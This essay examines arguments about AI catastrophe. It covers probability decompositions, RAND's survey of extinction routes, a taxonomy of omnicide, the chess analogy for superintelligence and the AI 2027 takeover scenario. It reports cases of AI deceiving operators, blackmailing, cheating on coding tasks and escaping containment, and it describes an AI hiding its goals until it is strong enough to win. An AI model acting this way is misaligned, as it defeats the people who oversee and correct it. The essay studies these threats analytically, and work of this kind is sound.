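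They say in a footnote that they won't consider exactly how AI would destroy humanity, whether by military weapons, an engineered virus, gradual economic disempowerment or something else. They can leave this out because they define extremely powerful AI as AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. A reader like Archer, who doubts that even a superintelligence could kill everyone, should therefore count that doubt toward the probability of a technical plateau. Many readers won't think to do so, because "scientific barriers" suggests difficulty in building AI rather than in killing everyone.

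### The same beliefs in both layouts

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of failures, as Cappelen and colleagues do, so we can convert his original numbers into probabilities for their survival stories if we keep his 2070 deadline and drop his last step. His 35% chance that nobody can build the systems becomes the chance of a technical plateau. His 20% chance that there is little incentive to build them stands in for the chance of a ban. The match is loose, but either would keep people from building the systems. Alignment gets 60%. Oversight gets 74%, or 1 − (65% × 40%), because it requires people to prevent either the trillion-dollar damage or its growth into disempowerment.

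The chance that all four fail is 65% × 80% × 40% × 26%, which is 5.4% again. If a person carries her beliefs over exactly, the layout doesn't change her estimate.

The alignment fan's total is 21.6%, four times Carlsmith's. She gives a ban the same chance that he gives weak incentives, and is slightly more pessimistic about alignment. More than half of the gap, on a ratio scale, comes from oversight, which she gives a 60% chance of failing, against his 26%. Most of the rest comes from the technical plateau, which she gives a 10% chance and he gives 35%. They may not disagree about the plateau, because hers has to last for thousands of years and his only until 2070.

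Real people answer each question as it comes rather than converting their beliefs like this, and many have answering habits that have little to do with AI. The next table shows what happens when people give every claim the same probability. In the last column, they accept a list like Soares's, in which six things must all go right.

| Probability given to every claim | Catastrophe needs six steps | Any of four stories saves us | Survival needs six things |
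|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.006% | 41% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 6.3% | 98.4% |
| 80% | 26% | 0.2% | 74% |

The figures in the table are all chances of catastrophe. The person in the top row distrusts any specific claim about the future. When asked how AI would take over, she thinks catastrophe is practically impossible, but when asked how humanity would survive, she gives catastrophe a 41% chance, even though she has learned nothing new in between. The person in the bottom row finds most claims believable, and the same change of question makes catastrophe seem far less likely to him.

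So asking for survival stories should raise the estimates of a skeptical audience and lower those of a trusting one. Support theory predicts that naming ways to survive will make survival seem more likely, but Cappelen and colleagues criticize each story as they present it, which could cancel the effect. The table exaggerates how much layout affects careful people's estimates. Carlsmith, for example, gave different steps different probabilities, ranging from 40% to 95%.

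### Dividing both sides equally

Making each side spell out the same number of steps doesn't fix the estimates, because the probabilities of catastrophe and survival can still add up to far less than 100%. Suppose a person gives 50% to each of three steps to catastrophe and to each of three steps to survival. Each outcome then gets 12.5%, and 75% of the probability is missing. Published numbers have the same gap: Carlsmith's three-step version gives catastrophe 4.6%, and Soares's illustration gives survival 22.5%, which leaves about 73% for neither.

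The meaning of the missing share depends on whether the steps are necessary. If they are only one way to reach each outcome, the totals are lower limits, and the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 4.6% to 77.5%. If each outcome requires all of its steps, the totals are upper limits, and they contradict each other because one of the two outcomes has to happen. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower limit but thinks few takeovers would skip his steps. In Soares's example, all three conditions are necessary. Carlsmith and Soares can't both be right, and counting steps doesn't show which of them is wrong.

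Another approach is to put the paths to survival and to catastrophe in a single sequence of questions. For example, do people avoid building dangerous AI? If not, does it seize control at once? If not, do people keep control for good? Two of the four endings are survival and two are catastrophe, and someone who answers 50% each time gets a 37.5% chance of catastrophe. If "yes" to the first question meant catastrophe and "yes" to the second meant survival, with the last question deciding the rest, the same person would get 62.5%. Each outcome would still have two endings, but the outcome that comes first gets half of the probability from the first question alone.

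Equal division therefore doesn't remove the problem, but answering in both layouts helps people find contradictions in their estimates. In Carlsmith's layout, the woman who gives every claim 20% thinks there is a 4% chance (20% × 20%) that misaligned systems do enormous damage and go on to disempower humanity. In the other layout, she gives oversight a 20% chance of working, which implies an 80% chance that nobody stops those systems. These are nearly the same event, so she needs to decide which figure she believes before she multiplies anything.

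## RAND's search for a way AI could cause extinction

Carlsmith gave the step from enormous damage to disempowerment a 40% chance without specifying a weapon. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation started the argument of September 2026, didn't name one either. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes him as writing that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needs to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity.

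A team at the RAND Corporation, a research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, had already tried to describe specific ways AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer (2025), who led the team, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he was skeptical that it could and proposed the project to find out. The team published its report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025.

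The RAND team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. One good scenario would refute the hypothesis, but no number of failed attempts to find one could prove it. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because hardly anything about an unprecedented event is conclusive.

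The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try. A plague that killed 99% of people and ended civilization would not count. They then examined three threats that people often call existential.

### Three routes

| Route | Main obstacle to killing everyone | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
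| Nuclear war | Too few warheads for so dispersed a population | Enormous loss of life, but no plausible way to extinction |
| Engineered disease | Communities that isolate themselves | Extinction, which the team could not rule out |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | Manufacturing on a vast scale without anyone stopping it | Extinction, though AI's part in it was unclear |

Vermeer argues that an AI would not cause extinction by launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in The Lancet that counts both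 malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, though unlikely ones.

The team found extinction by disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A few thousand people scattered over six continents might not find one another, though. The team also decided that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100%. The attacker would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely and could not rule it out.

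Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move toward the poles. But factories can make greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. To cause extinction with them, an AI would have to arrange the production of a few hundred million tonnes while evading international monitoring. According to The Sociable, the researchers call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", and add that they don't know what AI would contribute to it.

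Archer wanted to know whether any route to extinction exists. The RAND researchers expected to find none, but they found one that seems physically capable of causing it. Kaveh's objection still applies, since an industrial project of that size would be hard to hide. The researchers also point out that an attacker could combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone, and that a small surviving population might not withstand the next natural disaster.

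### Four things an AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks people could plausibly build an AI with all four, even unintentionally.

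The last requirement exists because killing the final survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists, includes a stronger version of this point, that superintelligence will arrive before AI systems that can sustain themselves. An AI that destroyed civilization would then stop running while some humans were still alive. This argument does not apply to an AI that waits until robots can run power stations and repair data centers.

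Like Carlsmith's steps, the four requirements are connected. Robots that could maintain data centers, for example, could probably operate chemical plants too.

### What to do with "very hard" and "not ruled out"

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not completely impossible, for AI to kill everyone. These two findings should affect different readers.

A reader who had assumed that a hostile AI could easily cause extinction should lower her credence in it after reading "very hard." Her credence in an AI catastrophe may change little, because that also includes a permanent loss of human control. Suppose she gives catastrophe 10%, made up of 6% for extinction and 4% for a loss of control that leaves survivors. After reading the report, she lowers extinction to 4%. If she thinks the AI would already have taken control before trying to kill everyone, the other two points move to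 loss of control, and her total stays at 10%. If she thinks it would have taken control by killing everyone, people might defeat it instead, and her total could fall to 8%.

"Not ruled out" is consistent with a chance of one in ten or one in a billion, so someone who already gives extinction a few percent learns almost nothing from it. It matters more to a reader whose estimate was close to zero because she thought killing everyone was physically impossible. She now needs another reason for an estimate that low, such as confidence that nobody will build an AI that would try to kill everyone. She should also take the climate finding more seriously than if it had come from people who were already warning about AI, because Vermeer's team started out expecting the opposite.

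### How much a failed search shows

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that the report's researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that they were trying to predict the choices of something far more intelligent than themselves.

Both complaints are about the chance that the search would have found an easy route if there was one. Let p be a reader's credence that some easy route exists, c the chance that such a route would be on the list, and d the chance that the team would recognize it there. If the team would never report an easy route that doesn't exist, her credence after an unsuccessful search should be

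p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd).

Suppose she starts at 50%, and thinks that if a route exists, there was a 40% chance that it would be on the list and a 50% chance that the team would then recognize it. The search had only a 20% chance of finding an existing route, so its failure should lower her credence to about 44%. If she puts both chances at 90%, her credence should fall to about 16%.

The first set of numbers seems closer for the search as a whole. For example, Goedecke lists hijacked robots and self-replicating nanomachines, and RAND examined neither as a separate route. Vermeer mentions nanotechnology only as something the most worried people expect an AI to use. For nuclear war alone, d should be much higher, because the main question is how much damage a known number of warheads can do, and physicists can check the answer.

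A reader who commented on the Observatory's article objected that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics ought to name a strategy RAND had missed. The objection has some merit. Researchers can count warheads without foreseeing an AI's plans, even if humanity is, as some people say, like a weak chess player who can't foresee how a master will win. A superintelligence would also have to meet the same requirements as an asteroid or any other cause of extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, lists them: eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and overcome humanity's ability to learn about the threat and respond.

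But several of the obstacles RAND identified reflect conditions in 2025 rather than limits on every possible agent. Countries can build more warheads, and engineers can build better robots. ABC News quotes the researchers as saying that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present". That could change if governments bring AI into their launch decisions. Arguments from physical limits can also be overstated. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* holds that runaway AI is impossible because it would need more energy and materials than Earth has, but none of RAND's three routes would need nearly that much.

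The Observatory's best objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. It notes that the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI might take control in a similar way and then have as long as it liked to kill people, if it wanted to.

This would remove some of RAND's obstacles. An AI needs to hide a chemical program only while people can still shut it down. So the finding that extinction would be very hard applies mainly to an AI that people can still resist. The Rotterdam example is weaker evidence that humanity could easily lose control for good. The Netherlands was fighting a much larger army that had already invaded, and it was free again five years later because other countries had kept fighting. If an AI took over the whole world, nobody outside would be left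 to fight it, but the whole world is also harder to take over than one small country.

RAND's narrow definition of success was a reasonable choice for a report about extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction needs its own argument, because even an unprecedented disaster wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. They distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, which could happen gradually without any disaster. Each outcome needs separate evidence, so showing that extinction is difficult to cause does little to rule out the other two.

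Other RAND researchers took up one of them soon afterwards. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) considers what governments should do when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, whether or not anyone expects the failure to lead to extinction.

### Warning signs and things to prevent

Vermeer was skeptical that probability estimates help policymakers much, and the report gives them more specific information than a bare 10%. The four requirements suggest what to watch for, such as AI systems gaining control of chemical plants, robots that can maintain power supplies without people, and AI that deceives its operators. Vermeer says developers had already seen signs of deception. The routes suggest what to prevent, and he recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse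 gases and better surveillance for pandemics. These measures would also reduce the danger from human attackers, so they are worthwhile even if no AI ever tries to kill people.

His other recommendation, against shutting down AI development, is harder to justify on this basis. He argues that the benefits are too large to give up for the sake of a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". Whether he is right depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. At one in a million, the benefits could easily outweigh the risk, but at one in ten, far fewer people would accept it. The team studied whether an AI could cause extinction, which isn't enough to estimate how likely that is.

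Later work at RAND used scenarios to prepare responses. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, then examined three drastic ways to fight an AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, and deploying specialized AI against it. Work like this can be useful even if the scenario never happens, because the same response might help in many others.

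### Five categories that cover every case

Two months after RAND's report, the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman answered the question differently in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They wrote it because people kept asking them and others "But how?" They define omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans. They sort such events by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrate each category with a story.

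| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy and politics, farming becomes unprofitable, and most of the remaining people starve |
| States | Automated defenses respond to each other's attacks until a local conflict becomes a global war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a disease |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations and then carry it out |
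| AI | AI systems win a war for control and later use the surviving humans as raw material |

Whoever causes the catastrophe need not intend to kill everyone. In the third story, the company protects its own staff and hopes to use the vaccine as leverage, but the bargaining fails.

Critch and Tsimerman divide omnicide into five categories. Four cover intentional killing, one for each group of possible killers, and the fifth covers killing that nobody intended. Together they include every possible case, and each case goes in the first category that fits, so none is counted twice. The probability of omnicide is therefore exactly the sum of the five probabilities. RAND's three routes can give only a lower limit, because an AI might use a fourth.

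The list has no catch-all, but its categories still include unknown routes. Someone estimating the chance that an AI deliberately kills everyone has to allow for methods she hasn't thought of. It is also easy to make a list exhaustive without showing that anything on it could happen. Sorting omnicides by the day of the week on which they begin would do that. Sorting by intention is more useful because the categories call for different kinds of prevention. Better security around AI systems might stop a terrorist group from using them, but it wouldn't stop farmers from selling their land.

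The classification also shows a gap in RAND's search. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, and the first of the four requirements is an objective to cause extinction. The Sociable quotes the researchers as limiting this claim to the three scenarios they studied, so the claim doesn't rule out danger to the species from an AI without that objective. In Critch and Tsimerman's first story, for example, nobody aims to cause extinction.

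Their list also omits probabilities and solutions. It excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and futures in which people live on without power, so even a perfect estimate for all five categories would not give the probability of an AI catastrophe. But "almost all humans" includes disasters that RAND would count as survival, such as the plague that leaves 800,000 people alive.

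The stories also contain little detail about the part RAND examined most closely. In the one about individuals, the attackers practice until they have solved every problem, then launch their plan and kill most or all of humanity. This doesn't help a reader who doubts that such an attack is feasible. The starvation story at least suggests what someone would need to work out: how much farmland a machine economy would use, whether people could grow enough food on the rest, and whether they would still have the power to stop the machines from taking it.

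## The chess answer: expecting defeat without knowing the moves

Critch and Tsimerman answered "But how?" with stories. Many people who expect a catastrophe decline to tell one, and they usually defend this with a comparison to chess. Someone playing a far stronger opponent can be almost sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat her.

Yudkowsky has argued this way for years. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an early essay on the website Read the Sequences, he asks what he can mean by calling Garry Kasparov a brilliant chess player when he can't predict Kasparov's moves. He could only guess at the best move, and he would guess the same for a lesser grandmaster. But he can predict who will win. He compares this to riding to the airport with a friend in an unfamiliar city, when he can't guess any of the turns but knows where the car will end up.

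In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's companion website makes the same argument about the chess program Stockfish, under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* The smarter an AI is, they write, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it wants. The book also discusses how AI could beat humanity in a fight, in a chapter called "We'd Lose", and tells a takeover story in another part, according to the website's *Resources for Chapter 6*.

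### What a chess rating predicts

Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a gap of 1,000 points this is 1 / (1 + 10^(−2.5)), or 99.7%. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics, so it does what Yudkowsky describes. It predicts the result without predicting the moves.

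Yudkowsky explains why this works in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). A vain amateur called Mr. Humman gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master. A neighbor tells him he would need a rating of about 2,330 to have that chance against someone rated 2,400, which matches the formula. Humman objects that no single number could sum up his style. She replies that ratings are useful because of a pattern that didn't have to exist: if one player usually beats a second, who usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third too.

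People know that Stockfish is stronger than they are from an enormous number of games. An amateur who has never faced Stockfish can still estimate her chances, because a chain of shared opponents connects her to it. No such chain connects humanity to a superintelligence. Even in chess, such estimates become unreliable when the gap in skill is very large. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates his rating at about 1,100 and calculates a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish. He thinks his real chance is probably much lower, about the same as his chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

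### What replaces the past games

Without past games, the expectation of defeat depends on the assumptions that AI will be far more capable than people, that its aims will conflict with ours, and that ability is enough to win. Suppose someone gives the first a 70% chance, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 60% if both are. She then puts the chance of defeat at 21%. If the chess comparison persuades her that the more capable side wins 99.7% of the time, her estimate should rise to about 35%, but no higher, because the comparison is not evidence about how capable AI will become or what its aims will be.

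The assumption about capability doesn't require AI to be better than people at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes chess positions that Stockfish misjudges, even though Stockfish beats every human player. So a list of tasks that AI still fails at doesn't show that people would win.

In chess, the rules guarantee that the players' aims conflict. Yudkowsky writes in his essay that he can predict Kasparov's result only because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do, and that he can predict reaching the airport only because the friend driving him wants him to catch his flight. But Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict". If that is right, we can't predict the outcome from the AI's ability alone, just as a passenger can't predict the destination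 without knowing where the driver wants to go.

Yudkowsky answers that almost any open-ended goal would give an AI reasons to take resources people need and to stop people from building a rival AI. He may be right, but that is a separate argument about the goals AI systems will have, and it needs its own evidence.

People who ask "how, exactly?" usually doubt the remaining assumption, that ability is enough. An ordinary chess game can't test this assumption, because both players start with the same pieces.

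### Starting without a queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's position to an amateur's against a grandmaster and thought it pointless to go into the details of the fight. titotal tested this claim by playing against the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. Chess players have long used this handicap to make uneven matches interesting.

The rating formula had given him less than one chance in a million of beating Stockfish. With Stockfish missing its queen, he won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, he won two of four. With only a rook missing, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

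The volunteers behind another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions of it that are stronger opponents in handicap games. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a network they trained specifically to play with pieces missing, which beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman 14–2, with two draws, after giving up a knight. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) report larger tests.

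| Program | What it gave up | Human opponents | Program's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Queen | titotal | 10% |
| Stockfish | Rook | titotal | About 97% |
| Leela | Rook | 17 club players and masters, slow games | 71% |
| Leela | Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, blitz | 75% |
| Leela | Queen, in return for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, blitz | 41% |

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the rating of AlphaZero, a program similar to Leela, at about 3,500. A player that strong should score 99.95% against the field in Jerusalem, whose average rating was 2,166. Leela started without a rook and scored 71%. The estimate based on AlphaZero's rating would have been badly wrong for these games because it assumes that both sides start equal.

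But the handicap a person needs to beat an engine isn't fixed. titotal, a casual player, easily beat Stockfish when it had no queen. Leela Chess Zero's developers say that a human now needs to be almost as strong as an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even with their queenless program at blitz. Blitz explains part of the difference, since they estimate that a slower pace is worth about 600 rating points to a strong human. The rest probably comes from Leela's training. Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, and he lost more than he won on his first day.

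Experts also misjudged how much the missing pieces would matter. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost 9.5–4.5 at blitz to a program that was missing a rook, which he had expected to make more of a difference. Even though chess has fixed rules and centuries of recorded games, people had to play these matches to find out how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill. Nobody can run that test for humanity against a superintelligence, so neither side of the debate should be confident of its intuition about who would win.

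titotal accepts that his experiment can't show what a missing queen would correspond to in a real conflict. He thinks secrecy, new technology and the chance to turn people against each other would help the more intelligent side. On the other hand, an AI discovered early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity.

### Other reasons not to name a route

Some people decline to say how AI would cause a catastrophe because a critic given one route tends to refute it and stop there. A speaker can reduce this risk by giving several routes and saying how much of the total probability of catastrophe each one accounts for, as the safety researchers surveyed in 2020 did.

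Others say that any concrete story is almost certain to be wrong in its details, and that an expert in biology or war will notice the mistakes and distrust the rest. The first point is true of any detailed forecast, yet military planners still learn what they lack by writing scenarios that never happen as described. The second is a reason to consult an expert before publishing, but not much of a reason to publish nothing, because experts who see no account at all may conclude that nobody has thought about it.

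A more serious reason for not describing a plausible scenario is that the description might help someone carry it out. Some people who worry about AI say they keep their most plausible scenarios to themselves for this reason, or because AI companies train their models on what people post online. Others reply that anyone able to act on such a scenario has probably thought of it already, and that open discussion could lead to laws that prevent it.

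How much harm publication could do depends on the detail. "An AI might design a pathogen" wouldn't help an attacker, while a list of which genes to change could help a great deal. Most people who ask "how, exactly?" would be satisfied with something in between, such as which steps are hardest and why an expert thinks they are possible. If even that is too dangerous to publish, the speaker can show the route to a few biologists or security officials and let them say in public whether they found it convincing. Without some such check, listeners can't tell whether the speaker really has a dangerous secret, so the claim alone gives them no reason to raise their estimates.

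### The argument about nanotechnology

The most troublesome example has been nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that orders biological parts over the internet and uses them to make microscopic machines that kill everyone. He called this a lower bound because a superintelligence might find something better. He thought losing to such a system would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second.

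The dispute was already old by then. In *For FAI* (2013), a materials scientist complained that writers on AI kept bringing up nanotechnology without dealing with the physics. Moving individual atoms into place takes a lot of energy, and the scientist compared building things that way to making a Lego model by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. The scientist also cited the conjunction rule, by which AI together with nanotechnology is less probable than AI alone, and worried that colleagues would dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

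The scientist was nevertheless "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human AI could take control by ordinary means, such as manipulating people and rigging elections. One commenter agreed that nanotechnology was a distraction. Another said it was only one of a dozen technologies an AI might use, so the chance that at least one would work was high. The rest of the discussion was mostly about chemistry. One person pointed out that bacteria are already tiny self-copying machines and haven't consumed the planet. Another answered that jets fly faster than birds, so what evolution has produced doesn't show what an engineer could build.

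In 2022, *Contra EY* began by remarking that Yudkowsky doesn't find the question of exactly how AI would destroy humanity very interesting. It then attacked his example, questioning whether an AI could do such a thing without trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares give their latest answer in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on their book's website. They still think a superintelligence could probably develop nanotechnology mostly by thinking, without a long period of experiments. But they say this guess "isn't critical to the argument", and that their book's takeover story deliberately doesn't rely on it.

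Critics find this exasperating because they refute the example and are then told they missed the point. Whether they did depends on what they showed. Suppose twelve technologies could each give an AI a decisive advantage, and each independently has a 20% chance of being feasible. There is then a 93% chance that at least one is feasible. If a critic shows that nanotechnology is impossible for a reason specific to carbon chemistry, eleven technologies are left and the chance falls only to 91%.

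But suppose the critic shows that nanotechnology would take decades of slow laboratory work, and that the other technologies probably would too. If that halves their chances to 10% each, the chance that at least one is feasible falls to 69%. So the objection about trial and error is more important than the objection about atoms, because how far thinking can replace experiments matters for nearly every technology an AI might invent.

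The defenders also need to decide whether Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example is evidence that an AI could win or only an illustration. A good refutation should lower his estimate at least a little if the example is evidence, but if it is only an illustration, it shouldn't have raised anyone's estimate. It is unfair to treat it as evidence until someone refutes it and as an illustration afterwards. It may also be a poor illustration for readers who find nanotechnology weapons outlandish, since experiments on unpacking suggest that naming an implausible example can make the whole category seem less likely.

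### Claims that nobody can check

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make the most thorough case for requiring evidence of this kind. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes predictions about today's AI systems, and so could be shown to be wrong, rather than for an actual hostile superintelligence. They say a theory that predicts only what superintelligent systems will do is unfalsifiable in practice, because nobody could test it until the argument was already over.

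On the book's website, for example, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI models behaving badly, including one that resorted to blackmail and one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and say this is what they would expect if AI has alien motives. Yet they treat friendly behavior as very weak evidence of good motives, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are very human behavior. They add that by the same reasoning we could explain away anyone's kindness, and suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

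Bad behavior can reasonably count for more than good behavior as evidence of an AI's motives. Suppose an AI with alien motives would misbehave in 30% of tests and one with decent motives in 5%. One bad result multiplies the odds of alien motives by six (30/5), while one good result multiplies them by only 0.74 (70/95). But good results must still lower the odds, and with these numbers, six good results in separate tests would roughly cancel one bad one. Someone who raises her estimate after bad results but never lowers it after good ones has made her belief impossible to refute.

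In the best reply, a commenter on the essay argued that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AI systems are very capable. For example, an AI can't carry out a long deception until it can plan one. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce such behavior in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. If so, the critics have made their position hard to refute.

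The complaint about testing is mostly about what AI will want, so a mechanism for killing everyone wouldn't answer it. A detailed story about a plague in 2035 is no easier to check today than the claim that AI will kill us. It would be easier to check if it included earlier events, such as AI agents starting to hide their mistakes from the people who supervise them. Even without a mechanism, people can measure how capable AI systems are and whether they resist correction. The escape of OpenAI's agents is evidence about how well companies can contain their systems, but much weaker evidence about whether the systems would want to kill anyone.

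In Reason magazine, the review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and finds only "a daisy chain of thought experiments". That is a fair challenge to a book that argues extinction is nearly certain. It is weaker against someone who puts the chance at 5%, because a claim that something might happen needs much less evidence than a claim that it will.

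### Knowing what to prevent

Another complaint is that "you'd lose anyway" gives nobody anything to do. If the most likely routes to catastrophe are disease and starvation, governments could improve their defenses against both, but they can't prepare for an unspecified defeat.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that building superintelligence should be banned. If an AI had ten ways to win, blocking three would barely reduce the danger.

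This reply works best for an AI so capable that it has ten ways to win. A weaker system might have only one or two, and then closing one could stop it or slow it down, which gives people time to notice. A ban also requires large sacrifices, and a government asked to accept them can reasonably want to know more about what it would be preventing. It needs good evidence that the danger is real and that the ban would reduce it, but it doesn't need a full scenario.

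### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, object to the assumption that a capable enough AI would defeat people. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world around it. An AI that could plan a war would still need weapons to fight it. People can therefore limit the danger by limiting what AI systems control, even if they can't limit how intelligent the systems become.

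titotal's chess games support this distinction, since taking away the queen reduced what Stockfish could do without making it play any worse. His example from outside chess is that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to your data center. AI Impacts adds that an AI that killed everyone while it still relied on human society would probably doom itself too.

The best reply is that an AI may be able to choose when the conflict starts. Stockfish has to play when titotal starts the game, even if it is missing its queen. Readers of his experiment pointed out that a rogue AI would have no reason to reveal itself at its weakest. It could wait while companies gave it access to bank accounts, laboratories and factories because it was useful, and it might never have to seize anything.

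Barnett and colleagues think there would be time to correct mistakes as AI systems become more powerful. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend time at a similar level of power. Yudkowsky and Soares object that what works on a system too weak to win may fail on one strong enough to win, and that people would get only one attempt at moving from the first to the second. An AI that behaves well while it is weak may be safe or may be waiting until it can win, and a slow increase in its power doesn't show which.

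The distinction between capability and power is therefore sound, but how reassuring it is depends on whether people keep the power for themselves, which they can monitor. An AI that only answers questions is like a chess player without a queen and some other pieces, and letting it run a power grid and design its own successors would give it most of its pieces back.

### When "you can't know the moves" is a fair answer

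A beginner can't expect to be told which move Stockfish will beat her with. But if she asks whether it could beat her without its queen, "it plays better than you" doesn't answer the question, and in titotal's case it would have led to the wrong prediction.

Likewise, someone who accepts that a superintelligence would be far more capable than people, have conflicting aims and be in a position to act on them has no good reason to lower her estimate just because nobody can say what weapon it would use. Archer and Marcus doubt that any amount of intelligence would be enough to kill everyone, and the chess comparison holds only if they are wrong about that. A reply to them should address factories, armies and time.

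Even the beginner can learn roughly how she will lose. A good teacher would tell her that she will leave a piece undefended or overlook a threat, and Stockfish will then trade pieces until her position is hopeless. In Jerusalem, Leela won most of its games by making the position so complicated that its opponents eventually missed something. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* adds that experts can follow most of AlphaZero's moves once they see them. So people can know roughly how the weaker side will lose without knowing the moves, and someone who is confident that humanity would lose should be able to say roughly how.

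They should also be able to say what would make them less confident, perhaps a decade in which AI systems run large parts of the economy and still accept being switched off, or good evidence that new weapons always take years of testing that people could detect. If they can't name anything, they are using the chess comparison to protect their estimate from evidence.

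## AI 2027 and other complete takeover scenarios

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe an AI takeover month by month. They admit that guessing the plans of an AI more capable than any human is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They guessed anyway because they thought the project would lose much of its value if it ended with the claim that the AI would somehow find a way to win.

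Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI 2027 team. Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it more readable, and they published it in April 2025.

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models in February 2027, which intensifies the race between the two countries. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 has goals OpenBrain didn't intend, and it secretly works against the company. Researchers find signs of this and write a memo, which someone leaks to the press. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to keep using the model.

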